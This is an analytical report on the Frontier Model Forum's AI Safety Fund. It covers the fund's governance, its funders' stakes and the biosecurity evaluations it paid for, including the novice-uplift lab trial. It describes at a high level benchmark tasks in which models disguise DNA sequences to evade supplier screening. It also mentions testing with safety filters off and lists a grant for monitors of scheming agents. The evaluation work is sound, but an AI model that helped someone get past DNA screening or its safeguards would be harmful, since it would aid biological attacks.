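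The Forum's board had six directors at the time of the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, and every one of them worked for a member company:

- Nicole Foster, a director at Amazon Web Services
- Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic
- Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind
- Polina Zvyagina, director of AI policy and governance at Meta
- Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft
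- Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI

At least four of the six have jobs in policy or public affairs. People in such jobs are paid to notice how news will affect legislation, and pooling money from several companies does not remove that interest. The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, but that restriction applies to the association, not its members.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, after the fund's launch, and are not among the fund's named contributors. Two companies that apparently gave the fund nothing thus help oversee its manager, while the four philanthropic partners that did give have no seat on the board. If the board decides on grants alone, the fund loses the moderating effect that donors could have had by sharing in the decisions. The board might leave grants entirely to the staff, but the Forum has published no rule to that effect.

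The staff also depend on the member companies for their budget. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum required firms to commit to at least three years of financial support, according to its *Membership* page. This commitment makes it harder for a company to punish the Forum for an unwelcome grant by leaving. If the requirement applied to the four founders from the start, their initial commitments would have ended in July 2026.

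#### Who chose the second round of grantees

Applicants submitted their last proposals at the end of January 2025, more than three months before Meridian announced its closure, so Meridian could have finished choosing the winners by then. The fund's old homepage seems consistent with that, since it said the Forum would share "funding outcomes" from the recent cycle. But the Forum's annual report says the Forum "awarded" the grants in November 2025, which could mean it chose the winners or only signed the contracts. The December announcement credits "a rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers.

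How much of the money the Frontier Model Forum has controlled depends on who chose the second-round grantees. The Forum now describes the fund as a $12 million initiative, with $4 million granted in the first round and more than $5.2 million in the second. That leaves at most $2.8 million, before any administrative costs. The Forum has had discretion over less than a quarter of the money if Meridian chose the second-round grantees, and about two thirds if the Forum chose them.

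#### Which safeguards the Forum restated

The promise not to bar critics, the conflict-of-interest policy and the advisory committee do not appear in the December 2025 announcement, the annual report or the fund's current page. Their absence does not amount to a repeal. The promise was a term for applicants, so one would not expect to find it in an announcement of winners. The existing grant agreements may also have kept their protections under the new manager.

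A new call for proposals would be a better test, because the Forum would have to decide whether to keep the old wording. Instead, it has reserved the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. If it invites researchers to do that work, as Meridian did in the first round, it may never need to publish new terms.

### Whether closeness to the companies helps

The handover notice on the AI Safety Fund's old homepage recommended the Forum for its closeness to AI developers and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. The wording of the surviving copy is probably accurate, but it is unconfirmed because searches did not find the original page.

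There is a serious case for this view, because the Forum knows far more about AI and biology than Meridian, a general consultancy. The Forum's AI-Bio workstream held regular meetings with biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies, and used the meetings to write briefs on how to classify tests and on when a model's abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. In March 2025, the member companies also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A manager with that background can see which tests developers lack and avoid paying for one they already have. It might also persuade a company to give a grantee access to an unreleased model, which Meridian had little power to do. Developers are also more likely to change what they do in response to research they helped to shape.

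The objection is that the Forum learns what is urgent mainly from the companies. If all six members would rather not know something, it may never appear on a list of bottlenecks, even if nobody suppresses it. In a brief from the same workstream, the Forum also proposed, on its members' behalf, three levels of disclosure for the results of biological safety tests: public, restricted to trusted experts, and private. That distinction is sensible for dangerous information, but the Forum now also manages grants to outsiders who test its members' models.

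Most of the benefits of closeness to the companies don't require giving them control. The original design put company experts on an advisory committee while an outside body managed the money, and Meridian had planned from the start to draw on the member companies' expertise, according to the notice copied by Granted AI. The companies could have kept that division of work by hiring another administrator. With over 100 applicants waiting and Meridian closing within months, handing the fund to the Forum was probably quicker, but that justifies only a temporary arrangement.

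How much independence the fund lost in the handover depends on how strong an outside check Meridian had been. Meridian had other clients and no AI product to protect, but the companies had picked it, its committee was to include their experts, and it had filled the first round by invitation. Still, it could have refused a company's request without answering to a board of company employees. The Forum does answer to such a board, and it has announced no outside body to serve as a check in Meridian's place.

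### The philanthropic partners' ties to the companies

The philanthropic partners were the other possible source of independence, but two of the four had invested in Anthropic, one of the fund's four contributing companies, more than two years before the fund began. When Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. Schmidt also had a more obvious but less direct tie to the contributing companies as Google's former chief executive.

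The size of their current holdings is uncertain. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that funders such as Tallinn are "pretty leveraged into AI", meaning their wealth depends heavily on how AI companies do. Chen also mentions that Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which would make any stake an early investor had kept easier to value and sell.

An investor in Anthropic might gain from a study that embarrassed OpenAI and lose from one that led to strict regulation of every developer. Such a donor may also worry about AI catastrophes and want alarming findings made public, so the investment does not determine how that person would vote on a grant. But it is hard to defend the assumption that two of the four partners are neutral donors with no stake.

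Schmidt Sciences also funds research with AI companies elsewhere, though this is a much weaker tie than owning shares. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and two government institutes as supporters of a £15 million research fund.

No comparable tie is publicly known for the Packard or McGovern foundations. Large endowments often hold shares in companies such as Microsoft and Google through index funds, but a small part of a broad portfolio gives a foundation little financial reason to care about one study's results. These two foundations would be the partners best placed to offer a neutral view if the fund's rules gave them a say.

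## What the biosecurity grants went to

The AI Safety Fund has paid for at least six biology projects in two rounds of grants, and four of the projects measure what AI models can do. The two oldest, a virology test and a set of prompts about bacterial weapons, show most clearly what the money bought.

### The two rounds

Meridian ran the first round by invitation only. In an April 2024 update, the Frontier Model Forum said that Meridian planned to name the winners on the fund's website that July. Another update on the grants appeared on the site in November, but the site no longer opens, and searches have found no full list of winners elsewhere. Grants in the round totaled about $4 million, enough for eight or nine projects if they were about as large as those in the second round. Only the two biology benchmarks have been identified.

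The second round was an open competition, and its biosecurity call closed on 20 January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum mentions parallel calls on cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images or other media), though none of the winning titles refers to synthetic content. Across all the calls, 11 of over 100 proposals won grants, a success rate of at most 11%. The rate for biosecurity alone is unknown. The grants totalled about $5.2 million, an average of $473,000 each, which is almost exactly the middle of the range the biosecurity call offered. Four of the winners seem to be biosecurity projects, and under that call's limits they would have received between $1.4 million and $2.4 million in total.

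The Forum announced the winners on 11 December 2025, 325 days after the biosecurity deadline. Meridian's closure explains some of the delay, but Meridian didn't announce that it was closing until more than three months after the deadline. Projects could then run for up to a year, so a team that proposed a test in January 2025 might not finish it until late 2026, in a field where developers release new models every few months.

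The Frontier Model Forum seems not to have held a third round. In August 2026, it still listed only the first two on its page about the fund.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built the Virology Capabilities Test with a first-round grant. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, with original photographs and microscope images. Troubleshooting is worth testing because textbooks describe how a procedure should go, and a novice is more likely to get stuck when it goes differently. A model that can look at a photograph of a failed culture and suggest the cause could replace some of the advice a student gets from an experienced colleague.

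Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, who designed the test, published the first scores in April 2025. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. Both scores look low partly because an answer gets credit only if it includes every true statement in a question and no false ones.

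The experts scored 22%, but most of them presumably get their own experiments to work, so a person can score low on the test and still be good at lab work. A model's score of 44% shows that it can give expert advice on hard problems, but it's weak evidence about whether a novice with that advice would succeed.

Since then, the models have pulled further ahead. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) treat the models' lead over experts on virology troubleshooting as established. SecureBio has also assessed a pre-release model that beat every human expert score on its question-based biology tests. A developer can no longer cite a below-expert score as reassurance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all rapidly saturated, including some designed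 to capture practical laboratory skills. Models now score so high on these tests that the results barely separate them. Epoch AI is unsure what this implies for the actual risk, because benchmarks leave out so much of real laboratory work.

The test's first headline result was alarming and concerned a product of OpenAI, one of the fund's contributors. Nobody suppressed it, which is relevant to the fund's independence. But this may be the kind of bad news that developers mind least, because a model that knows more than most virologists impresses customers even though it worries legislators, whereas a finding that a company's safeguards fail would have no such upside.

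The test is available to company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, but not to the general public. This keeps the questions out of the training data for new models and away from people who might learn from them. The test has also reached policymakers through the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites both the test and the Forum's account of its biology grants.

### The bacterial benchmark

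Nemesys Insights, a research company, built the other first-round benchmark with Frontier Design Group. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that a low total score on existing benchmarks can hide a dangerous capability. A model might fail three quarters of the questions in a long, miscellaneous set, while its correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. They also argue that earlier tests concentrate on advanced science, although people with little training are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help.

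The team first mapped the whole course of a bacterial attack, including parts that involve no biology, such as avoiding detection. The map has 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Biosecurity specialists and people without that background then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might need answered. The researchers cut these to 1,361 by merging duplicates and removing questions that were easy to answer without AI or that concerned terrorism in general.

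To turn the map into a test, the team collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from a web-based writing process, from exercises in which participants played attackers, and from older benchmarks. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, report that 1,010 remained after filtering. The team mainly removed prompts whose answers someone could easily find with ordinary search tools, because a model that gave the same answers would add little to the danger. This brings the benchmark closer to measuring uplift than a plain knowledge test is, but nobody in the project compared people working with and without a model.

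#### What the pilot found

The prompts call for long answers and have no answer key, so people have to grade the responses. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports how 15 specialists rated 942 answers from one open-source model. On scales from 0 to 10, the answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard to the public. The model refused about 8% of the prompts, but the researchers had already worked to reduce refusals.

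How worrying these results look depends on what counts as a dangerous answer:

| An answer counts if it scores high on | Share at the stricter threshold (6 out of 10) | Share at the looser threshold (8 out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, or accuracy and completeness together | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Hazard, accuracy and completeness all at once | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The same model's answers can thus give a figure of almost half or of one in a hundred. Ackerman and colleagues combine several such measures into letter grades. The model received a B+ at the stricter threshold and an A− at the looser one, and they judge its biosecurity risk to be relatively low. The grading is fairly generous, since the model got an A for safety even though 17.8% of its answers crossed the stricter hazard threshold. The researchers are open about all of this and suggest that users choose a threshold to match their own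 tolerance for risk, which means that a developer grading its own model would decide how strict the grading is.

The pilot paper also contains an error. Its breakdown by category puts the share of answers that meet the broader definition at the stricter threshold above 75% in every category, which is impossible if the overall share is 47.6%. The overall figure fits the other results, so the breakdown is probably wrong. The error doesn't affect the letter grades for the model as a whole, but it would mislead anyone using the breakdown to decide where a model needs better safeguards.

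#### What came out after the hazard review

In June 2025, the benchmark was finished but waiting for its information-hazard review. The papers appeared that December. They include an outline of the attack map, with details removed from four of its nine categories (weaponization, delivery, attack enhancement and operational security). People with an established record in AI safety can ask for the full version. The pilot paper describes the prompts without listing them and does not name the model, on the grounds that publicising a capable model that rarely refuses could be hazardous.

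Ackerman and colleagues do not name the reviewers, so it is unclear whether any of them had a stake in the companies. The published results are mildly reassuring, though, because they include the unflattering refusal rate in full, and the missing details come from the stages closest to carrying out an attack, which almost any careful reviewer would cut.

Leaving out the model's name is harder to assess. The stated reason is good, but the omission also means that no company had to answer for the result and other researchers can't repeat the test on the same model. An understanding among rivals not to embarrass one another would have led to the same omission, though there is no sign of one here, and the model may well have come from a company outside the fund.

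The pilot paper has no funding statement either. A reader who hadn't seen the Forum's announcements would not learn from it that AI developers had helped pay for the research. That is a fairly serious lapse for research on a product's dangers, and a grant agreement could easily prevent it.

### The second-round biosecurity projects

For three of the four biosecurity winners in the second round, the title is the main evidence of what the project does:

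- The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) is working on *AI-driven Detection of Protein Mimetic Biothreats with BioSentinel*. This sounds like a tool for spotting dangerous proteins that imitate other proteins, which would make it a defence.
- Faculty AI, a British AI company, is working on *Automated Red-Teaming for Biosecurity Risks*. Red-teaming means playing the attacker to find weaknesses, and automating it would let software do much of the work.
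- FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, is working on *Pioneering AI-Driven Experimental Design: Benchmarks for Responsible Innovation*. The title does not mention biology, but FutureHouse works mainly in that field.

All three teams had up to a year, so their results would have been falling due around the end of 2026.

SecureBio won another grant for *Evaluations to Assess Agent AIs' Execution of Tasks That Could Enable Large-scale Harm*. The grant may have come under the fund's separate call for research on agents, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), which capped grants at $500,000 instead of $600,000.

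#### SecureBio's benchmark for agents

SecureBio's ABC-Bench closely matches the title of its grant. Most older biology benchmarks consist of questions, whereas ABC-Bench has a model use software tools to complete three tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, disguising a DNA sequence so that it gets past the safety checks that suppliers run on orders, and programming a laboratory robot to join fragments. Liu and colleagues tested eight models and compared them with biologists who had doctorates or similar industry experience and at least two years of programming in Python. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and were paid $200 for each one they finished. Their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%, depending on the task.

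Every model beat the median biologist on each task it did not refuse. Two models had perfect scores on the robot task. To check whether success on a computer carried over to a real laboratory, SecureBio had one of OpenAI's smaller models write instructions for a robot. A person loaded the scripts and passed back error messages, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts.

The comparison probably understates the biologists' ability. Liu and colleagues point out that an expert would normally use a dedicated design tool for some of these tasks instead of writing code from scratch. Some of the biologists lost marks for programming mistakes that had little to do with biology. Only 9 to 13 people attempted each task, so their averages are also rough.

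It's unclear how much the AI Safety Fund had to do with the benchmark. The acknowledgments list Sentinel Bio (a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "additional collaborator organizations", which may include the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic and OpenAI used the tasks in reports on their models between May and August 2025, but the Forum didn't announce the second-round grants until that December. The grant therefore almost certainly didn't pay for the original tasks, though it may have paid for later testing or for the further tasks that SecureBio says it is developing.

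If the fund did contribute, the results are some of the best evidence that its grantees can publish findings that embarrass a contributor. They compare named models from three of the fund's four contributing companies on a dangerous ability, getting past DNA checks, and Google's comes out worst. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused this task every time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely refused any task and had the highest score on this one, at 78%. SecureBio also had philanthropic funding for the work, so it did not depend on the companies' goodwill to publish.

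The refusals also show a limit of testing only deployed models, because the tests didn't reveal what GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could do for someone who got around the safeguards. SecureBio had better access in its separate assessment of the pre-release model, which it tested with the biological content filters off. It apparently got that access directly from the developer.

### How developers use the tests on their own models

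Before releasing a model, a developer can run benchmarks like these and compare the model's scores with those of human experts to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on SecureBio's agent tasks in their model cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. The companies therefore directly use SecureBio's research, some of which they have paid for through the fund.

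An outside test is better than one the company writes itself, because the company can't choose easy questions. But the company still decides when to run it, how hard to push the model, what score counts as alarming and how much to publish. Paying for better tests, as the fund does, doesn't necessarily change any of those decisions. Epoch AI found that, apart from publicly described benchmarks, developers often disclose very little about the methods or results of their biology tests. Worry about helping attackers may explain some of this secrecy, but Epoch AI doubts that it explains all of it.

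An assessment of Amazon's Nova Premier model is an example of the division of labour. Nemesys Insights, the company behind the bacterial benchmark, selected 120 prompts and had three experts score each answer, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the critical threshold Amazon had defined for biological threats.

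Amazon published these unflattering numbers, so Nemesys evidently felt free to report them. Nemesys is still in a delicate position because it has won grants in both rounds from a fund that the Forum now manages, Amazon has a seat on the Forum's board, and Nemesys has also evaluated Amazon's model, presumably for a fee. SecureBio also relies on developers, for access to unreleased models. For specialists like these, the AI Safety Fund is only one part of a larger relationship with the industry. An independent grant process can't do much about a researcher's hope of getting the next contract or early access to the next model.

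### What the choice of projects suggests

The table sorts all thirteen known grants by their apparent purpose. For most of the second round, the classification relies on titles alone.

| Grantee | Round | Field | Project | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | 1 | Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | Measure risk |
| Nemesys Insights | 1 | Biology | Bacterial benchmark | Measure risk |
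| SecureBio | 2 | Biology or agents | Tests of agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Measure risk |
| FutureHouse | 2 | Probably biology | Benchmarks for AI-designed experiments | Measure risk |
| Faculty AI | 2 | Biology | Automated red-teaming | Test safeguards |
| Caltech | 2 | Biology | Detection of protein threats | Build defences |
| Morgan State University | 2 | Cybersecurity | People's performance with and without AI tools | Measure risk |
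| Nemesys Insights | 2 | Probably cybersecurity | "ICS" (probably industrial control systems) benchmark and uplift study | Measure risk |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 2 | Cybersecurity | Risks from agents that operate computers | Measure risk |
| FAR.AI | 2 | Unclear | Gap between models' safety and their attackers | Test safeguards |
| Apollo Research | 2 | Agents | Monitors to catch scheming agents | Build defences |
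| Institute for Decentralized AI | 2 | Agents | Oversight of networks of agents | Build defences |
| University of Toronto | 2 | Agents | Sanctions within groups of AI agents | Other |

Measurement is the largest category among the biology projects, with four of six, and in the second round as a whole, with five of eleven. Measuring a model's dangerous abilities can produce bad news for the companies, and the tests with published scores produced plenty. This counts against the simplest suspicion about industry money, that the companies would steer it away from such research. There is also little sign of the "industrial distraction" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, in which a company funds research on other causes of a harm. Caltech's project comes closest, because tools for detecting dangerous proteins could shift responsibility from AI developers to the companies that make DNA.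 But it is one grant of six, and such a tool would be useful whoever paid for it.

A subtler suspicion is that the fund pays for research that developers would want anyway. All of them need good biology tests. If the free-rider argument is right, a pooled fund will pay for such tests but underfund research that all the companies would prefer not to see, such as a study of whether they keep their own safety promises. None of the thirteen titles suggests such a study, but the 2024 calls asked only for technical work, so perhaps nobody proposed one.

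The second-round biosecurity titles also leave out two of the six topics that the call suggested: removing dangerous knowledge from models and building safeguards that survive tampering. Results on either could be inconvenient for a developer that releases its models for download. But four grants are too few to reveal a preference. If each had been equally likely to address any of the six topics, there would be a 20% chance that none addressed these two. Faculty AI's red-teaming might also cover part of these topics.

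#### The innocent explanation

The fund's stated purpose from the start was measurement. In an April 2024 update, the Forum described the first round as support for new methods of evaluating models, "including evaluations, red-teaming, and benchmarking". The fund's grants for tests fit that purpose and are not grounds for suspicion.

Other funders' choices support this explanation. Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both paid for ABC-Bench, which suggests that people who worry about biological risk wanted such tests for their own reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is less independent than Sentinel Bio, because much of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a partner in the AI Safety Fund and an early investor in Anthropic. Measurement was also a sensible place to begin, because it is hard for a government to decide how strict to be with a model, or for a developer to decide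 which safeguards to build, without some idea of what the model can do.

But this explanation doesn't rule out company influence, since the companies wrote the fund's purpose when they launched it. They would have shaped the agenda mostly then, before there were any grants to examine. Some of their influence is still visible in smaller things. The call from Meridian Prime recommended nine papers to biosecurity applicants, and two of them came from Anthropic and OpenAI. While that call was open, the Forum published a classification of biological safety tests, based on advice from experts at its member companies and from outsiders. Ackerman and colleagues later used the classification's definition of a benchmark.

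People who work on the same problem need shared terms, and developers know a lot about testing models, so none of this is sinister. The reading list even included a paper in favour of broader risk assessments over evaluations for specialised biological tools. Still, this suggests how funders could shape a field without rejecting any proposals. Researchers who want a grant read the recommended papers, adopt the funder's categories and propose work that fits.

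A related concern is that the first round of grants may have influenced who won later. SecureBio and Nemesys were invited into the fund's first round and then won places in the open competition, where applicants' track records counted in their favour. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, rewarding already productive researchers carried forward the effects of earlier industry funding, even when the later funder had no bias. Two groups are far too few to show that this happened here, and they may have won again simply because they had delivered useful benchmarks the first time.

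### The missing records

The public records are too incomplete for a firmer judgment of the fund's agenda. They don't give the amount of each grant, and counting projects treats a $350,000 benchmark and a $600,000 one as equal, so the balance of spending between measurement and defence could differ from the table. They also omit the rest of the first round's grants, which account for most of that round's $4 million if they were of ordinary size.

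The rejected proposals would be more informative than either. If 30 teams had proposed ways to make open models resistant to tampering and none had won, the absence of such projects would look deliberate, but it would mean almost nothing if only one weak proposal had arrived. The Forum could settle this by publishing the number of proposals and awards for each of the six topics, without naming the losing teams or revealing dangerous information.

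## The laboratory trial the Forum helped to fund

Much more is public about a laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to find out whether AI models help novices with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. The models' high scores on written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test had not answered that question.

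### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, each with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Both groups spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, five days a week, for eight weeks.

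Participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The researchers treated the middle three as the core because building a virus from its genetic sequence requires similar skills. The tasks used low-risk materials and no task used the product of another, so completing all five did not amount to building a virus from scratch.

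Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could not ask another person for help. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including those released during the study. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous questions, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than for ordinary customers.

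### The results

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did so. Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also gives success rates for the individual tasks.

| Task | Internet plus AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
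| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in keeping cells alive, where the AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher. That gap fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 17 points and statistically significant (P = 0.025). This second result deserves less weight, because it leaves out everyone who dropped out and because the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for their number. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

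Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at all but the last step of assembling DNA. Since so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would make success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% chance that AI helps at least a little.

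Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

### What "no significant difference" means here

The main result had a P-value of 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a trial like this would produce a result at least as favourable to AI about 76% of the time. This is not the same as a 76% chance that AI makes no difference. The result is unsurprising if AI doesn't help novices, but it is also compatible with a fair amount of help.

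There were only nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anything from about 1.6% to about 17%.

The trial is evidence against a very large effect. Active Site chose its sample size by assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and the data are hard to reconcile with a rise to 40%. But the low success rates left the trial with little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial would need roughly 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance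 of detecting a smaller rise, from 6.6% to 9.4% (the pooled factor of 1.42).

The funders seem unlikely to have wanted a trial too weak to find anything, because outsiders overestimated the novices too. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records, who made their predictions before the results were in. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. If those forecasts had been right, the trial would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

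The results somewhat reassured the forecasters. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. AI companies share an interest in such reassurance, but here the evidence partly supported it.

#### How long the reassurance lasts

The trial tested models from mid-2025. How far its result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, better models might not help much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND that points to bad advice from the models as another cause. The analysts read the AI group's conversations with the models and its laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which began with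 a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer.

Many of the 56 people in the AI group whom Hong and colleagues had counted as passing that step had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that had made manual skill look like the main obstacle. The models had often misled people, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

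This doesn't change the main result, but it means the result will go out of date sooner. SecureBio has won grants from the AI Safety Fund and its staff helped with the original trial, so it isn't a complete outsider. Still, its interpretation is less reassuring for AI developers than the one Hong and colleagues first published.

### Which pot the money came from

Active Site's grants came from the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, put its cost at $1.9 million in an essay for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. How the three funders divided the cost is not public.

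It is also unclear whether the Forum's share came from the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum announced the trial in June 2025 in the same update as the fund's two biology benchmarks, and gave the fund's email address for questions. Packard is also one of the fund's contributors. But in the update, the Forum credits the fund only with the benchmarks and describes the trial as a project of the Forum and Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues thank the Forum and do not mention the fund.

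The fund also seems an unlikely source of the money. Meridian, which still administered the fund when the trial began, had limited first-round grants to research on deployed models, whereas Active Site's participants used models without their usual filters. The Forum therefore probably paid from its own budget, which comes from its members' dues. Its tax returns should confirm this if they list a grant to Active Site or to Panoplia Laboratories, the nonprofit's former name.

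If the money came from membership dues, it was still pooled industry money, but from a slightly different group of companies. Amazon and Meta would have contributed, although neither is a named contributor to the fund. The fund's written terms, such as its promise not to bar critics, would not have applied.

The trial cost about $12,400 per participant, and its total cost was more than three times the largest grant in the fund's 2024 biosecurity call. It is a good example of a useful study that one company might not have funded alone. Righetti suggests that companies could pool money to pay for future trials, or that government AI safety institutes could run them, but considers staffing a bigger obstacle than money. Setting up this trial took four people more than a year.

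### What the funders could influence

Hong and colleagues disclose that they consulted the funders on parts of the design, but say the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the study. An advisory board also advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative among its ten members. The Forum's representative was evidently its executive director, Chris Meserole, who is listed as a member.

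In June 2025, the Forum promised that an "independent advisory board of biosafety and national security experts" would review all results before publication and determine whether and when they came out. A board that includes the head of an organisation that paid for the study is not independent of the study's funders in the ordinary sense, even if most of the other members are. A better option was to let the Forum's representative comment on hazards without taking part in the decision to publish.

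How much this matters depends on how the board made decisions, which is not public. Two members out of ten could not have stopped publication under a majority vote, but either funder had a veto in practice if the board worked by consensus.

The results were mildly good for AI companies, so they did not show whether the board would publish bad news. The paper came out about six months after the last laboratory session, which is not slow for a study of this size. If 30% of the AI group had completed the core tasks, the companies would have had a strong motive to delay publication, and the board would have had a respectable reason to do so, since such a result might encourage attackers. Hiding the trial altogether would have been difficult, though, because the researchers had registered it publicly, the Forum had announced it, and 153 participants knew about it.

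#### The companies' help

Hong and colleagues thank 15 employees of the six companies on the Forum's board for help with "study design and operations", but don't specify who helped with which. Some may have only set up accounts, which would be harmless. If any suggested changing a task, a company with a stake in the result would have had some influence over the test.

The researchers also depended on three of the companies for the models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI presumably arranged for their safety classifiers to be switched off for the trial, since ordinary users generally can't do this. Such access is an advantage of being close to the industry, but any of the three could have weakened the study by refusing it.

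Participants could switch freely between the three companies' models, and the main results do not separate them. OpenAI's models accounted for about 42% of the use, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. A finding of large uplift would therefore have been bad for all three companies, and no result could have singled one out. Rivals who pay for research jointly might well prefer such a design. There was also a good statistical reason for it, since dividing 77 people among three companies would have left about 26 in each group, far too few for a trial that was already short of statistical power.

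#### The declaration of no competing interests

The paper declares no competing interests. That may be correct in the narrow sense that no author worked for a member company or owned shares in one. However, Active Site is looking for funders to repeat the trial, and the Forum is an obvious candidate. The hope of another grant is a conflict of interest in the sense used here, though a common one. The paper does name its funders, so readers can judge for themselves.

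### What the trial's safeguards protect

Active Site took precautions that would make its measurements more trustworthy regardless of who funded the trial. It registered the main outcome before participants began, so the researchers could not choose the most convenient comparison afterward and present it as the main one. Couriers mixed samples from both groups before scoring, and the scorers did not know which group had produced each sample. The statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers that others can check. The analysis code is also public.

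After the study ended, the researchers cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the planned level because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They also replaced the planned statistical test for the main outcome because so few people had succeeded. They made both changes before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

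The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helps. This choice ran against the companies' interests because it made it easier to report statistically significant uplift. A test of whether AI helps or hinders would have given P-values roughly twice as high for the task of keeping cells alive.

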